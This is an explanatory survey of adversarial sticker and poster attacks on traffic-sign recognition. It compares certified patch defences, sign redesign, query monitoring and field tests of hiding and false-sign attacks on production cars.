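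This check loses much less accuracy than column voting. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, compared their own method with PatchCURE, a later and more efficient version of the two-mask defence, on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. Recent methods based on column voting certify about 41% of ImageNet pictures against a 32-pixel patch, with clean accuracy of about 71%.

| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified, one patch | Certified, two patches |
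| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | no guarantee |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | no guarantee |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Against one 32-pixel patch, which covers about 2% of the picture, the best certified accuracy in the table is 28 points below clean accuracy. The gap can be much smaller with only ten classes. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchCURE reached 93.7% certified accuracy and 99.4% clean accuracy. The last column covers attacks with two patches. The classifier must then give the correct label under every combination of four masks, and fewer than one in six ImageNet pictures pass that test with 32-pixel patches.

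Zhou and colleagues also point out that the two-mask certificate applies to the clean picture, but a deployed system may receive only the altered one. If a patch has fooled the unprotected classifier, hiding the patch changes the label, so the altered picture fails the consistency check. The two-mask defence may still return the correct label, but it can't certify it. MRCert uses extra masks so that it can certify some of these pictures. It returned a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the unprotected classifier, while PatchCURE did so for none.

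The number of mask pairs also makes the check slow. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one round of overlapping masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them cover each possible patch position. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Their method also assumes one patch of known size.

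Road signs are harder to defend than the images in these benchmarks. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs against one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified between 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. A mask large enough to cover the patch can also cover the symbol in the middle of the sign, and speed limit signs for 30 and 80 look the same without their digits. One classifier misclassified about 3% of images with a mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed limit signs was classified correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks.

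Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on masked signs, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a larger one. With the defence running, the larger network labelled 93.7% of clean signs correctly, almost 34 points above its certified accuracy. It labelled 85.7% correctly when the researchers added digital patches designed to fool the classifier without its defence. The 60.0% is the safer figure because it holds for any patch of that size, including one designed to beat the defence.

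### Redesigning the signs

Governments decide what road signs look like, so they could also defend against attacks by redesigning the signs. Shua and colleagues, including Mahmood Sharif, who had worked on the adversarial eyeglass frames, searched for designs that are harder to attack. They kept each sign's outer shape, because it carries meaning, and changed the symbol and its colour. For each sign, they trained classifiers on five alternative symbols and kept the symbol that gave the best accuracy under attack. They then adjusted the colours step by step while continuing to train the classifier. Colour mattered more than the choice of symbol.

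The redesign raised accuracy most, by 25.18 percentage points, against tiny changes spread over the whole image. Against four stickers, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 83.9%, and accuracy on unaltered signs rose slightly, from 95.8% to 97.1%. In an online study, 108 participants identified 93% of the signs redesigned to resist stickers and 94% of the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They did slightly worse, at 90%, on the signs redesigned to resist tiny changes.

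The experiment covered seven sign types, none of them a stop sign, and used synthetic images with digital stickers. Shua and colleagues say the approach is not ready for use on roads and that future designs should account for colour blindness. Any country adopting it would have to replace its existing signs, and the remaining 16% of errors under attack would need another defence.

### Eykholt's case for defending the whole system

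In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Kevin Eykholt (by then at IBM Research), Ahmed and colleagues argue that work on defences has stalled because reviewers let attack papers assume too much and defence papers too little. They say a paper on a new attack can assume full access to the model without explaining how the attacker got it, while a new defence has to protect the model on its own, even from attacks that nobody has invented yet. They counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. They cite Eykholt's own 2018 stop-sign paper among those that assume highly privileged access.

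Eykholt and colleagues propose treating the model as one part of a system that can monitor its users and respond to them, as a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. Most attacks need to query the model repeatedly to refine an input, and successive queries are nearly identical. In tests on CIFAR-10, a white-box attack on an adversarially trained classifier needed about 21 queries on average, and a black-box attack about 72. They then added Blacklight, an existing detector that looks for similar queries, and set it to store the last 50. It stopped 93 of 100 white-box attacks and 87 of 100 black-box attacks before they succeeded. With an ordinary classifier, it stopped only 59 and 76, because attacks on a weaker model often succeed after too few queries to be detected. Query detection therefore works best alongside a robust model.

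An attacker can hide the probing among harmless queries. Attackers succeeded only about a quarter of the time with 35 harmless rounds between attempts, but almost always with longer gaps. Eykholt and colleagues reply that this takes time and money, and that a wrong guess about the detector's memory reveals the attack. They also found no false alarms among more than 130,000 test images and voice commands, but these were separate photographs and recordings. A car's camera normally produces one nearly identical frame after another, so a detector that flags similar inputs would need a different rule for a car.

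A more serious difficulty is that a sticker attack may not involve probing the target. The attacker can run RP2 on their own copy of a model, where nobody else sees the queries, so the first adversarial input the target receives can be the finished sticker on the street. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who already has a working adversarial input. They also accept that someone could use ordinary-looking queries to train a substitute model and then attack it offline, but they offer no solution.

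Offline attackers are limited because their attacks transfer poorly to other models. The team's 2018 stickers for YOLO v2, for example, seldom fooled Faster R-CNN outdoors. An attacker might therefore want to test a sticker on the target system, but with a car that could mean driving past a sign on private land, which would look like ordinary driving. The wider argument for defending the system is stronger than the evidence on queries, since a car can have safeguards outside the classifier, such as remembering a sign it has already detected.

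### The case for assuming an adaptive attacker

The stricter standard that Eykholt criticizes arose because defences repeatedly failed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many published defences only obscured the gradient, the signal that an attack follows to find errors, and left errors that a modified attack could still find. They concluded that researchers should test a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack accordingly. Eykholt and colleagues quote their statement that "it is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

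Two years later, nearly every new defence came with a test of this kind, but the tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. One defence kept only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which made its output jump unpredictably and left ordinary attacks with no useful gradient. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the input. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%, so the classifier was easier to fool with the defence than without it.

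Those attacks show that a defence's success against existing attacks may be little evidence that it will stop new ones, though they targeted isolated models and so don't show that monitoring is useless. The same caution applies to Blacklight, which stopped most ordinary attacks but failed when the attacker spaced out the queries widely enough. Eykholt argues more convincingly that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can eventually beat it.

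Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to estimate when a robust model is worth using. If all errors are equally harmful and the robust model defeats every attack, the robust and ordinary models perform equally well when $pA=z$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, and $z$ is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. In the German sign experiment, an unprotected classifier scored 99.2% on clean signs and the certified one 93.7%, a loss of 5.5 points. By this formula, the defence would be worth using only if attackers had altered more than about 5.5% of the signs the system reads.

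Raff and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that errors caused by an attacker and ordinary errors are equally harmful, and it is a poor assumption for a stop sign. If an error caused by an attacker were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, their model would put the break-even point at about 0.06%, or one altered sign in 1,700. The true threshold would be higher, because the certified classifier does not defeat every attack.

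## The stop-sign example in safety debates and tests on production cars, 2018 to 2026

Break-even calculations like Raff's depend on how often someone will attack a model. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" and was then at Google Brain, made a similar calculation for two ImageNet classifiers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the summary of a keynote lecture. The more robust classifier would be worth using only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of its inputs. In the lecture, Goodfellow used the stickered stop sign to explain why security needs different tests from ordinary machine learning. A month after publishing the summary, he and his co-authors questioned in a paper whether anyone would bother to attack a stop sign that way.

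### Chosen inputs and natural ones

Developers usually assume that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow pointed out that an attacker can break this assumption in two ways. The attacker can deliberately shift the test distribution towards unusual inputs that the model will get wrong, as in the stop-sign example, or find a single mistake and submit it repeatedly. A sticker left on a sign does both, because the altered sign is an unusual input and every passing car sees it.

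Goodfellow showed the sign again under the heading "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball". The norm ball is the set of pictures within a fixed distance of a clean one, such as those that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ at every pixel. He thought it was good for basic research but a poor model of real threats, and he used the stickers as an example of an attack not confined to it. He concluded that researchers needed more realistic ways to measure security, but not that cars on the road were in danger.

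Describing an attack as a shift in the distribution makes it sound similar to fog or a faded sign, but the two need separate measurements. For natural conditions $w$ that occur with distribution $W$, the quantity of interest is an error rate. For an attacker who can choose any alteration $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$, it is whether any of them works:

$$\Pr_{w\sim W}\big[f(x_w)\neq y\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

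Here $x_w$ is the sign $x$ as it looks in conditions $w$. As the 2017 tests showed, a model with a low error rate on ordinary pictures can still be fooled by a sticker. A model that resists every sticker of a certain size may still fail in snow, because snow is not one of the options in $\Delta$. At a workshop in December 2018, Anish Athalye drew the same contrast between excellent average-case and terrible worst-case performance. According to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), he added that the evidence conflicted on whether real systems were at risk.

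One of Goodfellow's own photographs shows an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He introduced it as natural but unusual data, then also counted it as an adversarial example because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. A picture found this way proves that a failure exists, but estimating how often users would encounter such failures would require a random sample of their photographs.

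### Simpler ways to attack a stop sign

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, mainly criticised work on defences. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that gave the attacker a randomly chosen clean input and allowed only a small change to it. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes.

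"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research," a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, described the altered street sign as perhaps the most common scenario that researchers used to justify work on adversarial examples. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at an intersection could cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. A sign lying on the ground defeats every model, at every angle and in any light, and knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designing stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on a particular car.

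Gilmer and colleagues then argued that cars have to cope with such failures anyway. Wind blows signs over, some intersections are missing a sign, and pedestrians wear T-shirts printed with road signs. Designers therefore need control systems that stay safe when sign detection fails. A classifier that resists tiny changes but is less accurate on ordinary signs might not be an improvement.

Gilmer and colleagues' comparison with putting a bag over a sign or knocking it down applies to the 2017 stickers, but their objection to tiny changes doesn't, since they themselves called the stickers "far from subtle". The best reply starts from their concession that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and last longer before anyone detects it. Drivers will notice a missing stop sign, and somebody will probably report it. But drivers may take stickers for vandalism and keep stopping as usual,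 so the stickers could stay up for weeks while affecting only cars with a vulnerable model.

This reply supports a narrower threat than most retellings describe. A car that can handle an intersection with no visible sign should also be able to handle a hiding attack. If a car can't, the sticker's only advantage over covering the sign with a bag is that it attracts less attention, and a sticker is less certain to work. The reply is stronger for appearing attacks. Human drivers could also see a counterfeit speed limit sign, so it is not a substitute for a pattern that a car detects as a sign but people take for a poster, and no other substitute is as simple as the bag.

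### The example in official documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues as an example of "physically realizable attacks" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It describes their target, a little confusingly, as "a road sign detection classifier", but then says that the *ShapeShifter* attack was harder because its posters had to fool a detector. The citation therefore supports a claim about classifiers. A NIST news item about an earlier edition was less precise, and gave the example of markings on stop signs that make an autonomous vehicle misread them as speed limit signs.

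In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Joint Research Centre published a report recommending that makers of autonomous vehicles put security at the centre of digital design. The dangers it warned of included stickers on a stop sign that keep a vehicle from recognising it, according to Out-Law News' *EU says autonomous car makers should prioritise cybersecurity*.

ENISA's *Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* separates intentional threats from unintentional ones, such as malfunctions in situations poorly covered by the training data. According to the report, the same technical challenges underlie both, so progress on one helps with the other. Although that may be true of research in general, a test with stickers can't replace a test in heavy rain, which the agency lists separately as a cause of poor sign recognition.

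### Thirty combinations on four cars

Earlier tests on commercial systems usually involved a single car or product. In the best-known test, from 2020, McAfee researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle line of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. According to ENISA, a Tesla read the limit as 85 and accelerated. Wang and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out whether published attacks worked on commercial cars in general. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the security conference NDSS in 2025.

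They named five candidate cars, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but did not say which four they had used, and called those four C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both. That gave five pairings of car and sign.

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One was the 2018 version of RP2, which the sticker team had designed to fool detectors. The others were SIB, by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and FTE, by Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Their version of RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of frames against the detector it was designed on, close to the original 63.5%.

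For the cars, they designed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN. With three attacks and five pairings, this made 30 combinations. They ran each one three times on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, that is, before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in all three runs.

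| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

Two successes in 30 give an overall rate of 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The RP2 stickers worked only when Wang and colleagues had designed them on Faster R-CNN, and SIB worked only when designed on YOLO v5. An attacker who couldn't practise on a C2 would have had no obvious way to pick the right version. Neither attack hid the speed limit sign from C2. FTE had the best published record, including a success on an unidentified commercial car, but it failed in all of Wang and colleagues' tests.

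The 2018 RP2 attack hid the stop sign from a production car every time, although it had hidden the sign from a research detector in fewer than one in five frames outdoors. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturer. They suggest that the company may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model, but they could not inspect the system to check.

Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination. An attack that works 37% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three runs, and one that works 63% of the time has the same chance of failing in all three. The overall pattern is better supported, because 84 of the 90 runs failed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by all five candidate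 brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### How a car's memory affects an attack

When Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks had failed, they found a design they call spatial memorization. With the car parked, they showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps one for three seconds at most.

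The design makes hiding attacks harder because the car remembers a sign it has detected even briefly, so the attack has to work throughout the approach. Appearing attacks become easier because they need to succeed only once. Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of road. A hiding attack must succeed in all five, which has a probability of $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. An appearing attack needs only one success, which has a probability of $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. The usual measure, an average over frames, would be 50% for both.

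To apply this to published attacks, Wang and colleagues divided the approach, of length $d$, into $n$ measured ranges. If a car travelling at speed $v$ needs $t$ seconds to memorize a sign, it has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to do so. With $f_i$ for the attack's success rate in range $i$, their scores are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

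for hiding and appearing attacks respectively. They measured the three hiding attacks outdoors up to 30 metres from a stop sign, then averaged the scores over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second. In the table, the transfer figures are averages over six detectors that the attacks were not designed on.

| Attack | White-box, average over ranges | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over ranges | Transfer, with memory |
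| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

These scores come from research detectors and a formula that makes two debatable assumptions. One is that an attack's success in each stretch of road is independent of its success in the others, so the rates can be multiplied. But a sticker that fools a detector at 20 metres may be more likely to fool it at 18 as well. If success in all five stretches of the earlier example depended on the same thing, such as the light that day, the hiding attack would succeed 50% of the time instead of 3.1%, and the real figure could be anywhere between the two.

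The score also counts a very late detection as a complete failure for the attacker. RP2 almost always hid the sign beyond 20 metres, and hid it in 65.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. At 25 mph, a car covers about 11 metres a second, so a stop sign that first appears on the display at 10 metres leaves the driver less than a second to react. If each 5-metre range counts as one chance to memorize the sign, RP2's score is below 1% over the whole approach but about 65% for the part beyond 15 metres. The second figure may matter more for a stop sign.

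Spatial memorization can't explain all the failed attacks on the four cars either. C1 no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the memory test, yet all six stop-sign attacks on it failed. C2 memorized signs and was the only car on which any attack succeeded. The simplest explanation for C1 is that the attacks did not transfer to its model, although a memory shorter than 20 seconds might have helped it resist them. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be one major factor.

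The slow test speed probably also made the attack harder. By their formula, a car that needs one second to memorize a sign has about 13 chances over 30 metres at 5 mph, but only about two at 30 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign throughout about 25% of the slow approaches and 81% of the fast ones. Driving faster also changes what the camera records, so only a test at road speed could confirm this.

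None of the 30 combinations reproduced the original 2017 error, in which a model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for later work because their outcome depends on whether the car replaces a memorized sign when it detects a different one. If the car keeps the first sign, the attack needs to succeed only at the farthest point where the car can memorize a sign. If the car replaces it, the driver might see a stop sign and a speed limit alternating on the display.

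### False signs on two cars

A car's memory of signs should make it easier to fake a sign than to hide one, and a test from November 2025 is consistent with that. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on production cars from two leading brands. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the NDSS one.

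DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. It steers the model towards pictures that a detector will report as the chosen sign. A second objective steers the model away from features that would let people recognise the sign. Without this objective, the pictures often contained the word "STOP". The finished posters look more like graffiti or a logo, and some include pandas.

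For the car tests, the researchers made posters showing a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and a false "Children Crossing" sign. They placed them directly ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

This is compatible with the 6.67% from the NDSS study because a false sign has to fool the car only once, while a hiding attack has to work every time the car could memorize the sign. With five chances to memorize a sign, a false sign that works 20% of the time at each chance would succeed in 67% of approaches, while a hiding attack that works 80% of the time at each chance would succeed in only 33%. The cars, the signs and the quality of the attacks also differed. In a simulation with eight research detectors, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average,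 compared with 17.0% for SIB's appearing attack. Since the car tests evaluated only DiffSign, they don't show how much of the 97% came from the better design and how much from the easier task.

DiffSign is also relevant to the objection of Gilmer and colleagues, because the attacker doesn't need to touch a real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest putting the pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. In their survey of 121 people, 21% took the DiffSign images for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought the DiffSign images were likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find them odd.

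As in the NDSS study, a person drove the car and success depended on what the display showed. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a highway could make an automated car brake suddenly and be hit from behind. They showed a vehicle reacting only in a simulator, where a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials.
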